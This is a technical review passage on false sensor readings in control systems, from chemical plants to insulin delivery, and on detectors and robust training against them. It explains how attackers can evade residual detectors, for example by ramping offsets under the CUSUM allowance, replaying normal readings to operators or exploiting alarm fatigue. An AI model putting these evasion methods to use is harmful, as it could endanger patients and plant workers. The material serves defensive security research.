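| Bias | x + b | Settles at r − b | As fast as the loop corrects an ordinary error |
| Ramp | x + ct | Drifts away from the setpoint at about rate c | Depends on c, and can be very slow |
| Scaling | kx | Settles at r/k | Similar to a bias |
| Freezing | The last value before the freeze | Drifts with outside disturbances, or keeps moving if the frozen value is off the setpoint | Depends on the process and the moment of the freeze |
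| Replay | Earlier readings | Receives corrections meant for earlier conditions | Depends on how much conditions have changed |
| Lost signal | Nothing | Depends on the controller's programmed response | Depends on that response |

Under a bias, ramp or scaling error, the reading still moves with the true value, so the loop keeps regulating the process, but around the wrong value. A scaling error does more damage the further k is from 1. With a glucose target of 110 mg/dL, a CGM that reads 10% too high makes true glucose settle at 100, and one that reads 50% too high makes it settle at about 73. A slow ramp can reach the same final bias as a sudden jump while changing each reading only slightly, which can help hide it from a detector.

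Freezing or replaying a sensor reading disconnects it from the process. The controller still issues commands, but it gets no feedback on their effects, so what happens next depends largely on the process. A room with a frozen temperature reading and a fixed heater setting will warm up until its heat losses match the heater's output. A filling tank has no such balance if its outflow does not depend on its level, so it will keep filling until it overflows.

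Replayed readings also contain normal variation, and the controller responds to it. If an AID system received a patient's lunchtime readings in the middle of the night, it could give insulin for a meal the patient had not eaten. Replaying the night's readings during lunch would instead leave the patient with too little insulin.

A controller can detect a lost signal and respond in a planned way. If it reuses the last reading instead, the loss has the same effect as a frozen reading.

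In each of these cases, the physics of the loop can limit the damage. A large tank or a heavy building responds slowly, so a short error may end before the process has moved far. Actuators also have a limited range, so once a false reading has fully closed a valve, a more extreme reading cannot close it further.

### The Tennessee Eastman experiments

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant, adapted from a real one, that control engineers use as a standard test. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) uses a simplified version to examine which false readings could make the plant dangerous. The plant combines two gases in a reactor to make a liquid. Its controllers normally hold the pressure at 2,700 kPa, partly by releasing gas through a purge valve. Above 3,000 kPa, the reactor could be damaged or explode.

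The simulated attacker could falsify one of three measurements: the reactor pressure, the production rate or the share of one reactant in the purged gas. Only falsifying the pressure led to a hazard. When the attacker held the pressure reading at its minimum, the controller closed the purge valve to raise the pressure, and the true pressure passed the 3,000 kPa limit after about 20 hours. In another run, the attacker halved the pressure reading, and the true pressure reached the limit after about 13 hours. The halved reading would have returned to normal only at a true pressure of 5,400 kPa, well above the limit.

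Extreme false values for the other two sensors disturbed the plant but did not make it unsafe. Losing the pressure signal was also harmless in these tests. The controller reused the last reading for 20 hours, and the pressure never exceeded 2,900 kPa in 20 runs, probably because the reading froze close to the setpoint and left the valve near a suitable position.

The reactor's slow response also limited an attack designed to avoid detection. The attacker first falsified the readings as much as possible, then reduced the error just before it would have triggered an alarm. By then the reactor had barely begun to respond, and the plant kept operating normally.

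Cárdenas and colleagues recommended protecting the pressure sensor first. They attributed some of the plant's resilience to its design, in which no single controller had access to every sensor or valve. They warned that large control systems are often less resilient.

Two years later, Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013) got a less reassuring result when they simulated the full model in *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*. The simulated plant had 41 measurements and 18 controllers, and it shut down automatically if it crossed a safety limit. They held each false reading at the lowest or highest value it had reached during a run with a strong natural disturbance, rather than using extreme values. The table gives the time until shutdown for some of the sensors.

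| Falsified measurement | Reading held low | Reading held high |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 1.8 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Feed of reactant C | 0.35 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Liquid level in the reactor | 1.5 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Feed of reactant A | 3 hours | No shutdown |
| Reactor pressure | 8 hours | No shutdown, but higher costs |
| Purge flow | No shutdown, but higher costs | No shutdown |
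| Share of product G | No shutdown | No shutdown |

A false pressure reading could still cause a hazard, but it was now one of the slowest ways to do so. False temperature readings worked much faster, partly because the reaction rate depends exponentially on temperature. A small change in temperature causes a disproportionately large change in pressure, which the purge valve is too small to correct quickly. A false reactor level reading caused trouble further along the plant, because the reactor's volume is more than three times that of either of the next two vessels. When the controller drained the reactor or held liquid back, the smaller vessels could not absorb the change. The tank formula shows the same dependence on capacity.

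Krotofil and Cárdenas attribute the difference from the earlier results to the full model's stronger nonlinearity and different control scheme. A ranking of dangerous sensors therefore applies only to the plant and controllers it was tested on, and a simplified model can miss the fastest hazards.

More extreme false values did not always shorten the time to shutdown. They made no difference for the pressure sensor, probably because the purge valve was already closed. For the flow of liquid out of the separator, one of the smaller vessels, they cut the time from around 7 hours to 8 minutes.

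Freezing the pressure reading was also more dangerous than in the simplified plant. Shutdown was unlikely if the freeze lasted less than 10 hours and likely if it lasted more than 15. A 10-hour freeze could have almost no effect or lead to a shutdown, depending on when it began. An attacker who could see the readings might therefore wait until a freeze was likely to cause a shutdown, whereas a random fault would often begin at a harmless moment.

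The full plant also recovered from two hours of false low pressure readings, and the controller returned the reactor to its normal pressure within three hours. Repeating the two-hour attack with one-hour breaks did not produce an unsafe pressure. Stopping an attack like this early can be enough for the plant to recover, but stopping an attack is not enough after an insulin overdose.

In a real plant, operators would have some of these hours to notice the problem and respond. An attacker could keep them from noticing by replaying normal readings on their screens. Krotofil and Cárdenas demonstrated this by connecting the simulated process to a real industrial controller. However, their model lacked the override controllers that many plants use to keep a process within its limits, so a real plant might last longer than the table suggests.

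A plant can also gain time by operating further from its limits, but this costs money. The Tennessee Eastman plant runs most cheaply just below its pressure limit, and Krotofil and Cárdenas cite an estimate that keeping a margin of at least 100 kPa raises operating costs by 5%.

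## Learned predictors and controllers under false readings

The controllers in the Tennessee Eastman experiments contained no learned parts, but false readings still shut the plant down. An attack that causes harm through a neural network might therefore have caused the same harm through an ordinary controller given the same readings.

Learning can make false readings more harmful in three ways. A small change in the readings may cause a large change in the output. A learned model may behave badly when its inputs are unlike its training data. A system that keeps learning while it runs may learn from false readings, and its outputs then stay wrong after the sensor recovers.

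### Small changes with large effects

The simple insulin controller in the earlier example gives one unit for every 50 mg/dL above the target. A reading that is 10 mg/dL too high adds 0.2 units, whether true glucose is 150 or 250.

Forecasts can be far more sensitive than this. Suppose a program predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead by extending a straight line through the last two readings, which are five minutes apart. If y₀ is the latest reading and y₁ the one before it, the forecast is

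$$\hat{y} = y_0 + 6\,(y_0 - y_1) = 7y_0 - 6y_1$$

If both readings are 5 mg/dL too high, the forecast is also 5 mg/dL too high. If the latest reading is 5 too high and the previous one is 5 too low, the forecast is 35 + 30 = 65 mg/dL too high.

This program has learned nothing, so extreme sensitivity is not peculiar to neural networks. But an engineer can see the problem in the two weights, 7 and −6. If an attacker can change each reading by up to ε, the largest possible change in any linear forecast with weights wᵢ is

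$$\Delta_{\max} = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

which is 13ε here. The same limit applies at every glucose level, and the engineer can lower it by fitting the trend to more readings.

A neural network's sensitivity to each input is the slope of its output with respect to that input, which, unlike a weight in a linear model, changes with the inputs. A false reading may barely change the output on most days, but the same error may change it a lot after an unusual combination of meals and doses. The network's average error on ordinary test data gives little indication of where those sensitive points are.

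### The worst reading an attacker can choose

The standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, also helps to define an attack. The process is in a state s, such as a glucose level and the insulin still active in the body. The controller takes an action a, the process moves to a new state with probabilities P, and the controller receives a reward R(s, a), which might be highest when glucose is near its target. The controller chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, π. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

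Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added a manipulated sensor to this description. The policy receives ν(s) instead of the true state s. The attacker must choose ν(s) from a set B(s), which contains the false states that are possible when the true state is s. The expected total reward becomes

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

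and the policy's worst-case value is the minimum over everything the attacker may do:

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{worst}}(s_0) = \min_{\nu:\ \nu(s) \in B(s)} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(s_0)$$

The controller chooses its action based on the false reading, but the process's response and the reward still depend on the true state.

Suppose true glucose is 120 mg/dL and an attacker can shift the reading by up to 15 in either direction, to anywhere from 105 to 135. With a target of 110, the simple controller gives its largest dose at the top of that range, 0.5 units instead of 0.2. Its dose never falls as the reading rises, so an engineer can find the worst single dose by checking the two ends. A neural network might give its largest dose at 127, so the engineer has to search the whole range, and over many cycles the number of combinations of readings becomes enormous. A search that finds nothing harmful does not prove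 that the network is safe, because a better search might find a harmful combination.

Nothing in the definition requires the policy to be learned, which makes a fair comparison possible. An experimenter can connect a PID controller and a neural network to the same process, allow the same false readings, and measure how much value each one loses:

$$\text{Loss}(\pi) = V^{\pi}(s_0) - V^{\pi}_{\text{worst}}(s_0)$$

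where the first term is the value with true readings. If the worst false readings cut time in range by 20 percentage points under the network and by 18 under the PID controller, learning accounts for 2 of those points. An experiment on the network alone would find the 20 points but could not show that an ordinary controller would have lost 18 of them anyway.

### An attack on a glucose predictor

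Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, attacked a published neural network that predicts glucose 30 and 60 minutes ahead. They used it as a substitute for the model in DreaMed Advisor Pro, an app that recommends insulin doses, because the app's maker does not disclose that model.

The data came from six people with type 1 diabetes, recorded over eight weeks, with about 10,000 samples per person for training and 2,500 for testing. Six models were each trained on one person's data, and a seventh was trained on everyone's. Without an attack, the root-mean-square error averaged about 18 mg/dL.

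The attacker could alter CGM readings on their way to the phone and could read, but not change, the records of meals, doses and fingerstick tests. The attacker did not know the network's structure. A software tool searched for false CGM values that would make the network forecast high glucose when the person's glucose was normal or low. "High" meant above 125 mg/dL when fasting and above 180 mg/dL after a meal. The table shows the attack's success rate for the patients whose models were least and most affected.

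| True glucose | Situation | Least affected patient | Most affected patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

The success rates are high, but the study did not test whether small changes in readings can have large effects. The tool could inject only high values, from 125 to 499 mg/dL in the fasting case and from 180 to 499 after a meal. If true glucose was below 70, the false reading was therefore off by more than 55 mg/dL in the fasting case and more than 110 after a meal.

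A program that repeated the latest reading as its forecast would have predicted high glucose every time the attacker altered that reading. The network sometimes did better. For one patient with low glucose after a meal, its forecast stayed out of the high range in 72% of cases.

Elnawawy and colleagues showed that the network was vulnerable, but not that it was more vulnerable than a classical predictor, because they did not attack one. They warn of a potentially fatal overdose, which is plausible if an app passes its recommendation straight to a pump, but their experiment ended with the forecast and did not simulate a dose or its effect on a patient.

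Differences between patients may matter more than averages. Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that a richer history gives some patients a more robust model, although they did not test this. If they are right, a manufacturer that reports one success rate for all users will understate the risk to some of them.

They also point out that attackers benefit from data they can read but not change. A network that uses doses and meals as well as glucose may respond differently to the same false glucose reading depending on those other inputs. An attacker who can see the commands sent to the pump can choose false readings that fit them. A flaw that only exposes the pump's data looks minor when a reviewer assesses the pump alone, but it makes an attack on the whole system easier.

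### A learned insulin controller with a failing sensor

A learned controller turns a false reading directly into a dose, whereas a forecast must first pass through a dosing rule. In *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2024) tested RL4BG, a prominent research controller that doses insulin using deep reinforcement learning. They simulated two classes of sensor malfunction, either of which a fault or an attacker could cause. Denial of service was the worst sensor failure they considered, while what they called subtle manipulations produced false readings that were harder to notice and lasted longer.

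They concluded that controllers of this kind "may be vulnerable" to such readings. Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2026), in *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, said more firmly that these controllers are vulnerable. The later chapter is an updated summary of the earlier work, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Neither abstract quantifies the harm or mentions a classical controller under the same malfunctions. The finding is a good reason not to connect RL4BG to a patient without further safeguards, but it doesn't show that a PID controller would have done better.

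A complete loss of signal would be a useful test for comparing classical and learned controllers. In a classical controller, an engineer writes the response to a missing reading and can choose a bad one, as the first infusion pump's designers did. In a learned controller, the response depends on how the software represents the gap. If it enters a zero, the network receives a glucose level that no living person has, and its training may not have constrained its output for that value. The predictor that Elnawawy and colleagues attacked has a separate input that marks missing readings, so the network does not treat them as zeros.

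### Forecasts that reverse the effect of insulin

Learned models can also fail when every reading is true. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, compared glucose forecasting methods on records from three insulin pump trials. They defined a low-glucose event as glucose staying below 70 mg/dL for at least 15 minutes, and counted it as detected if a method's forecast would have set off an alarm in the preceding half hour. They also examined the hour after a bolus, a dose delivered all at once, separately. The table shows the share of events that the best method detected in each group.

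| Age group | All periods | After a bolus, main text | After a bolus, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and over (112 people) | 99% | 50% | 64% |
| 6 to 13 (101 children) | 91% | 44% | 71% |
| 2 to 6 (102 children) | 93% | 32% | 72% |

Detection was worse in every group after a bolus, when the patient has the most insulin on board and a missed warning is most dangerous. The paper's main text and appendix disagree about how much worse it was.

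Average error was a poor guide to which methods gave useful warnings. In the children aged 6 to 13, one neural network had a root-mean-square error of 32.6 mg/dL when predicting an hour ahead, close to the best method's 32.5. The best method detected 87% of low-glucose events that far ahead, but the network detected so few that its score rounded to zero. Patients with well-controlled diabetes spend most of their time in the normal range, so a model can achieve a low average error without ever predicting low glucose.

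Namazi and Shakeri also tested whether the models could predict the effect of insulin. They trained new versions on data from a patient simulator in which an ordinary controller chose the doses. They then simulated the same two hours repeatedly for virtual patients not in the training data, changing only the insulin. They checked whether each model predicted the direction of the effect on glucose after two hours, and whether it could pick the best of nine bolus sizes.

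| Method | Correct direction, background insulin | Correct direction, bolus | Picked the best of nine doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX (classical, linear) | 43% | 78% | 68% |
| GRU (neural network) | 2% | 14% | 31% |
| iTransformer (neural network) | 2% | 15% | 9% |
| Glimmer* (neural network) | 2% | 31% | 11% |

Two of the networks did no better than choosing at random among nine doses, which would be right 11% of the time. All three ranked the insulin plans in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. A controller that relied on one of these forecasts to prevent low glucose could give more insulin.

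The likely reason is that the controller in the training data gave more insulin when glucose was high, so large doses and high glucose occurred together. The networks seem to have learned to treat insulin as a sign of high glucose instead of a cause of lower glucose. Namazi and Shakeri consider this explanation plausible but did not test it. It would explain why the networks forecast well under the usual dosing pattern and very badly when the doses change.

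This study also tested a classical method, ARIMAX, and the comparison does not clearly favour either it or the networks. ARIMAX was much better at predicting the effect of insulin, but it was still wrong more often than right about background insulin. Namazi and Shakeri caution that its success at picking doses may partly reflect the particular options it was given. On the real data, it detected 97% of low-glucose events in the oldest group but only 5% in the youngest.

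None of the readings in the study were false, and Namazi and Shakeri tested the forecasts without connecting them to a controller, which might have compensated for some errors. The results are still relevant to what happens when a CGM stops reading falsely high. The patient then has low or falling glucose and a lot of insulin on board. This combination resembles the periods after a bolus in which the forecasts missed so many events. A well-run system also seldom produces it, so a model has few examples to learn from. The model could miss the approaching low even though the readings are now correct.

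### Learned controllers in factories and buildings

Suppose a network learns to control a tank whose level stays between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. If a fault makes the sensor read 0.1 metres, a PID controller will open the inlet valve fully, which is dangerous but easy to predict. The network might open the valve, close it or leave it as it is, because no training example covers that level. It could be safer than the PID controller, but nobody would know without testing it.

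Extreme readings are also the easiest to reject. A range check on each sensor would miss readings that are ordinary separately but implausible together. For example, the tank's level sensor might freeze at 1.9 metres while the inlet valve stays wide open for an hour. In a working tank, those two readings would not occur together for so long. In a building, a sensor could show that a meeting room is empty while the carbon dioxide level there climbs. In both cases, the network would be working outside its training data.

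The experiments by Krotofil and Cárdenas provide a baseline for testing learned controllers in industry. Running a learned controller on the full Tennessee Eastman plant with the same false readings would show whether the plant shuts down sooner or later than it did under classical controllers. Successful ordinary operation, such as the 35-day run that Yokogawa and JSR reported, does not test this unless some of the sensors are wrong.

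A learned controller could also increase the danger without being unusually sensitive to its readings. If it earns its reward by cutting costs, it may run the Tennessee Eastman plant just below the pressure limit, which leaves less time to respond to any false reading. Designers can discourage this by adding a separate penalty C for unsafe conditions and limiting its expected total. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses diabetes as its test case, sets out the standard form:

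$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here d is the maximum expected penalty allowed. Because the limit applies to an average, it allows occasional serious violations. It also depends on conditions staying as they were in training. If a sensor gives false readings, the policy's actions change and the inequality may no longer hold.

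### Training with false readings

An obvious remedy is to include false readings in training. In adversarial training, the designer looks for the policy with the best worst-case value:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu:\ \nu(s) \in B(s)} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(s_0)$$

Usually, one learner controls the process while a second learns to disturb it. Training both takes a lot of computing, and the controller's policy may work only against the kinds of disturbance used in training.

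*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, tested on a simulated quadcopter drone. The training has two stages. In the first, a network called the teacher receives the sensor readings and facts available only in a simulator, such as which sensor is under attack, how large the error is and how long it lasts. The teacher compresses these inputs into a short list of numbers, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to fly the drone from that list.

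A real drone would not have the extra facts, so in the second stage a student network learns to reproduce the teacher's numbers from the last 200 time steps of sensor data alone. If l̄ is the teacher's list, l the student's list and a(·) the policy's action, the training minimises

$$\|l - \bar{l}\|^2 + \|a(l) - a(\bar{l})\|^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$$

The first term penalises differences between the two lists, the second penalises differences in the resulting actions, and the third penalises mistakes about the type of attack. After training, the drone flies with only the student and the policy.

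Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with an adversarially trained policy called RARL and with HRP, a hybrid that switches between a learned policy and a PID controller. They tested attacks on five sensors, including slowly growing errors in the GPS position. They also trained ARMOR and RARL against one type of attack and tested them on another.

| Test | ARMOR | RARL | HRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on each of five sensors, missions completed | 83–94% | 78–92% | 30–62% |
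| Slowly growing GPS errors, missions completed | 80.7% | 63.2% | 58.5% |
| Slowly growing GPS errors, crashes | 0% | 18.4% | 22.0% |
| Trained on GPS attacks, tested on gyroscope attacks, missions completed | 60% | 0% | Not tested |
| Trained on gyroscope attacks, tested on GPS attacks, missions completed | 70% | 5% | Not tested |

An unprotected learned policy crashed every time under the GPS and gyroscope attacks. Both forms of robust training did much better, and they performed similarly against familiar attacks. ARMOR did better against slow attacks and unfamiliar ones, which defenders should worry about most. It also needed about half as many training steps as RARL to reach a similar reward.

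When an unfamiliar attack affected two sensors at once, the drone using ARMOR completed only 50% to 55% of missions and crashed in 8% to 10%. A mission counted as complete if the drone finished within 5 metres of its goal, which is a generous margin. Slow GPS attacks pushed the drone an average of 3.2 metres off course. All the results come from one simulated drone.

Dash and colleagues did not test a purely classical controller under attack. ARMOR matched a published PID controller when nothing was wrong, and HRP, which is partly PID, did badly under attack, but neither result shows how a PID controller alone would perform under attack.

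The method may also transfer poorly to insulin delivery. A drone has several sensors that measure related aspects of its motion, so if the GPS position drifts while the other sensors register no movement, the student network can use the mismatch as evidence that something is wrong. An AID system usually has only one glucose sensor, along with records of insulin and perhaps meals.

No training method can recover information that the inputs do not contain. Suppose an attacker can shift a CGM reading by up to 25 mg/dL, and the controller receives 105. True glucose could be anywhere from 80 to 130. A patient at 80 should receive no extra insulin, while a small correction would help a patient at 130. If all the other inputs match too, the policy must respond to both patients the same way. The safe choice is to withhold the correction, which leaves the second patient's glucose too high. Dash and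 colleagues similarly warn that training against a very broad range of errors often produces overcautious policies.

Designers can also leave the network as it is and restrict what it can do. Venugopalan and colleagues, for example, use a simpler, conservative model to limit a learned model's doses.

### Learning from false readings

Suppose an AID algorithm updates its estimate of a patient's daily insulin need once a day with the rule

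$$\text{new} = 0.8 \times \text{old} + 0.2 \times \text{observed}$$

The patient needs 40 units a day, and the estimate starts at 40. The CGM then begins to read too high, the controller gives more insulin, and the algorithm records a need for 48 units a day, which is 20% too much. After n updates, the estimate is too high by the fraction

$$e_n = 0.2\,(1 - 0.8^n)$$

After five updates this comes to 0.134, or about 13%, and the estimate has risen to 45.4 units.

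The patient now replaces the sensor. The readings are correct immediately, but the estimate is still 13% too high, so the controller may keep giving too much insulin. If every later observation is accurate, the error shrinks by a fifth each day, falling to about 4% after five days and below 1% after twelve.

That calculation assumes that the observed need stays at 48 units. In a closed loop, the estimate can influence the doses, which the algorithm may then treat as new evidence of need. If the observed figure were always 20% above the current estimate, each update would multiply the estimate by 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.04. Five updates would raise it by about 22%, and it would keep rising. Extra insulin lowers the readings even when they are biased, which should eventually limit the doses, so the effect depends on how the algorithm distinguishes the insulin needed from the insulin delivered.

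A learning thermostat has the same weakness with milder consequences. If someone leaves a lamp beside its sensor, the house may appear to warm up in 30 minutes when it really takes an hour. The thermostat learns to start the boiler later, and the house is still cold on the first few mornings after someone removes the lamp.

Larger models can learn from false data when their developers retrain them. Elnawawy and colleagues examined 20 medical products that use machine learning and judged a few vulnerable to attacks on their training data. Most of these were products for hospitals or diagnostic centres, where the same equipment collects data from many patients. Someone who controlled that equipment for long enough could corrupt a model that many other patients depend on. Elnawawy and colleagues consider this harder than falsifying readings while a model is in use, because it takes many more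 false data points. A batch of defective sensors could produce that much false data without an attacker.

### Freezing updates and rolling back

Freezing means a system keeps controlling the process but stops updating its estimates while its readings are in doubt. In the insulin example, freezing after the first bad update would limit the error to 4%, and freezing after the third would limit it to just under 10%. Freezing prevents further damage but doesn't correct the existing error. It also depends on someone or something noticing the false readings, which a careful attacker will try to prevent.

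Pausing learning for a long time is also risky, because illness can raise a patient's need for insulin and the resulting high readings may resemble a sensor error. If the system stops learning whenever glucose readings are unusual, it will fail to adapt when the patient most needs it to.

Slower learning gives some protection without a detector. If each new observation had a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.2, five days of the same false data would raise the estimate by only 4.5%. But the error would take much longer to fade, and the algorithm would be slower to follow real changes. A fixed limit on how far the estimate can move from a clinician-approved value would cap the error however long the false readings lasted.

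Rolling back removes an error that has already built up. The system saves dated copies of its estimates and, when it detects a problem, restores the last copy from before the false readings began. In an AID system, each sensor change is a good time to save a copy, because a defect in one sensor usually ends when the patient replaces it. Throwing away a recalled sensor does not undo what the algorithm learned from it. If the software has a record of when the patient wore that sensor, it can restore the earlier estimate and repeat the later updates without the bad data.

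Rolling back a model that a company has retrained on data from many people takes more preparation. The company needs the earlier version and a record of which device supplied each reading, so that it can remove the suspect data and train again. Without that record, it has to return to the old version and lose everything the model has learned since. If the manipulation began before the company saved its oldest copy, it may have no clean version to restore.

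## Detecting false readings, and what detection cannot do

Freezing a model's updates and rolling them back both depend on noticing that the readings are false. Most detectors predict each reading and measure the difference between the prediction and the actual reading. This works against many faults and clumsy attacks. An attacker who knows how the detector works can keep the difference small, and a detector set to react to smaller differences raises more false alarms.

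### Predict, compare, accumulate, alarm

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, describe the usual procedure. A model of the process predicts the next reading from earlier readings and, in better versions, from the commands sent to the actuators. Engineers can derive this model from physics or fit it to past records. The detector subtracts the prediction ŷ from the reading y to get the residual:

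$$r(k) = y(k) - \hat{y}(k)$$

Here k is the index of the reading. The detector then applies a statistical test to the residual and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold.

Their example comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a room-sized plant in Singapore that purifies water in six stages and is used for security research. One controller starts an acid pump when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops it when the pH falls below 6.95. In the detector's model, the pH falls by 0.1 per time step once the pump has been on for 35 steps, and rises by 0.1 per step once it has been off for 20. When the researchers sent the controller falsely high pH readings, the pump kept running and the water became dangerously acidic. The model predicted a falling pH while the readings stayed high, so the residual grew and the detector raised an alarm.

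The simplest tests look at one residual at a time. For a single sensor, Tosun and colleagues use the chi-square statistic

$$g(k) = \frac{r(k)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of the residual when nothing is wrong. If ordinary residuals follow a bell curve, g exceeds 3.841 on 5% of readings, so a designer who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate sets the threshold there. If σ is 5 mg/dL for a glucose monitor, the alarm sounds when a reading is more than 9.8 mg/dL from its prediction.

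Other tests accumulate residuals over time, so that a small but persistent deviation eventually counts. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

$$S(k) = \max\big(0,\; S(k-1) + |r(k)| - \delta\big), \qquad S(0) = 0$$

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ, and then resets S to zero. The allowance δ must be larger than the average size of an ordinary residual, or S would keep climbing during normal operation.

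Suppose δ is 6 mg/dL and τ is 20. In the table, the first three residuals are ordinary noise. From the fourth reading on, a manipulated sensor keeps the residual at 9.

| Reading | Residual | Chi-square statistic (alarm above 3.841) | CUSUM (alarm above 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.56 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 3.24 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 3.24 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.24 | 18 |
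| 10 | 9 | 3.24 | 21 (alarm) |

The chi-square test never raises an alarm for a residual of 9, however long it lasts, while CUSUM raises one on the seventh manipulated reading, half an hour after the first. In Urbina and colleagues' second experiment, the acid pump stayed on when commanded to switch off but reported that it was off, and only the test that accumulates residuals detected this.

### Staying below the allowance

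CUSUM cannot detect an attacker who keeps |r| at or below δ at every reading, which in the example means residuals of 6 mg/dL or less. If S is zero and |r| is no larger than δ, then |r| − δ is zero or negative, so S stays at zero. The same holds at every later reading, so the attack can continue indefinitely.

A limit of 6 mg/dL on the residual does not necessarily limit the error in the reading to 6. Suppose the detector predicts each reading by taking the previous one and adding the change it expects from insulin and food. If b(k) is the false offset in reading k and the expected change is correct, the true values cancel out:

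$$r(k) = b(k) - b(k-1)$$

The detector measures only how fast the offset grows. An attacker who adds another 6 mg/dL at every reading can keep S at zero and still reach an offset of 42 mg/dL after seven readings, which is enough to cause the overdose described earlier.

A prediction based only on the records of doses and meals would not have this weakness, because the residual would contain the whole offset. But its errors build up over the hours, so δ would have to be much larger. Practical systems often use a Kalman filter, which blends a model's prediction with each new reading. The more weight the filter gives the readings, the more readily its estimate follows a slow drift in them.

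To stay exactly at the limit, the attacker has to know the detector's settings and calculate its predictions. Someone who has taken over the phone that runs a dosing app might be able to do this, but someone who leans a hot lamp against a thermostat cannot.

### The cost of false alarms

A CGM that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises

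$$288 \times 0.001 \approx 0.29 \text{ false alarms a day}$$

or about two a week. A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds excellent, but two unexplained alarms a week, some of them at night, could be enough for a patient to turn the detector off.

A building with 500 sensors that each report once a minute produces 720,000 readings a day. At the same error rate, its operators would get 720 false alarms. Alarms tend to cluster, because whatever makes one prediction wrong often makes the next few wrong too, so there would be fewer separate incidents.

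Real manipulation is also rare. If an attack happened once in every thousand patient-years of AID use, the detector's roughly 105 false alarms per patient per year would add up to about 105,000 for each attack. Sensor faults are much more common than attacks, so a detector that detects both is easier to justify.

Niu and Lam describe how an attacker could exploit alarm fatigue by triggering alerts until the user ignores or disables the monitoring. A high rate of false alarms would make this easier, because the extra alerts would look normal.

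The designer can raise the threshold, but that lets larger manipulations go undetected. The table gives the trade-off for a chi-square test, again assuming bell-curve residuals with σ = 5 mg/dL.

| False alarms per reading | Average frequency | Largest residual without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 a day | 9.8 mg/dL |
| 0.1% | 2 a week | 16.5 mg/dL |
| 0.001% | 1 a year | 22.1 mg/dL |

Urbina and colleagues argue that researchers should judge detectors by this trade-off. Researchers commonly measure the share of test attacks that a detector finds, but Urbina and colleagues point out that it is very easy to create attacks that a detector can find. They instead assume an attacker who knows the detector and always avoids it, and ask how much damage that attacker can do. In a poster, they plot the result for one system, with the average time between false alarms on one axis and the largest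 deviation an attacker can cause without an alarm on the other. The better detector allows less deviation for the same frequency of false alarms.

By this measure, tests that accumulate residuals did better than tests on single residuals, which most earlier research had used. Models that included the actuators' commands did better than models fitted to readings alone. Urbina and colleagues also found that the damage can depend on the controller as well as the detector. They used testbed experiments, simulations, and data from a working control system with more than 100 industrial controllers.

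The measure assumes a very capable attacker, so it gives an upper bound on the damage. This suits a safety engineer who wants to know whether an undetected attack could put the system in a dangerous state. If it can't, the system can tolerate the attacks that the detector misses.

### A bias that looks like a meal

Eating changes glucose far more than most attackers would need to. A detector that has no information about a meal will treat the rise as a false reading, while one that allows generously for meals may miss a real attack. Tosun and colleagues designed their detector to address this problem and tested it in the simulation described earlier, where a slowly growing bias began during a 75-gram meal.

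The patient announced the meal on time but estimated it at 60 grams. A Kalman filter used that estimate to predict glucose. For the first half hour, while the size of the meal was still uncertain, the detector used a wider threshold. If γ is the largest residual it normally accepts and r_max(k) is the largest extra residual that a 20-gram error in the estimate could cause, the temporary threshold for g(k) is

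$$\tau(k) = \frac{\big(\gamma + r_{\max}(k)\big)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

After seven readings, the software estimated the true size of the meal from the residuals, corrected the filter and returned to the normal threshold of 3.841.

Without an attack, the corrected estimate was 72 grams, close to the true 75. With the attack it was 79, because the software counted part of the bias as food. But the bias kept growing, and the detector raised an alarm soon after it returned to the normal threshold. When the researchers kept the wider threshold for the whole meal, the detector raised the alarm much later, and they note that an attacker could then avoid detection entirely by stopping towards the end of digestion.

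Tosun and colleagues' detector had a false-alarm rate of 5%. For a real patient that would mean about 14 false alarms a day, which is far too many for an alarm that wakes people up. The attacker also didn't adapt to the detector. They acknowledge that an attacker with full knowledge of the model could produce false readings with the same statistics as real ones, and leave that case to later work.

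The method also depends on the patient announcing every meal at the right time. In a fully closed loop, the detector would have to decide without meal announcements whether a rise in glucose came from food or a false reading. Ngabonziza and colleagues point out that a pump or controller failure can produce the same pattern as an unannounced meal. Glucose and insulin records may therefore not be enough to identify the cause.

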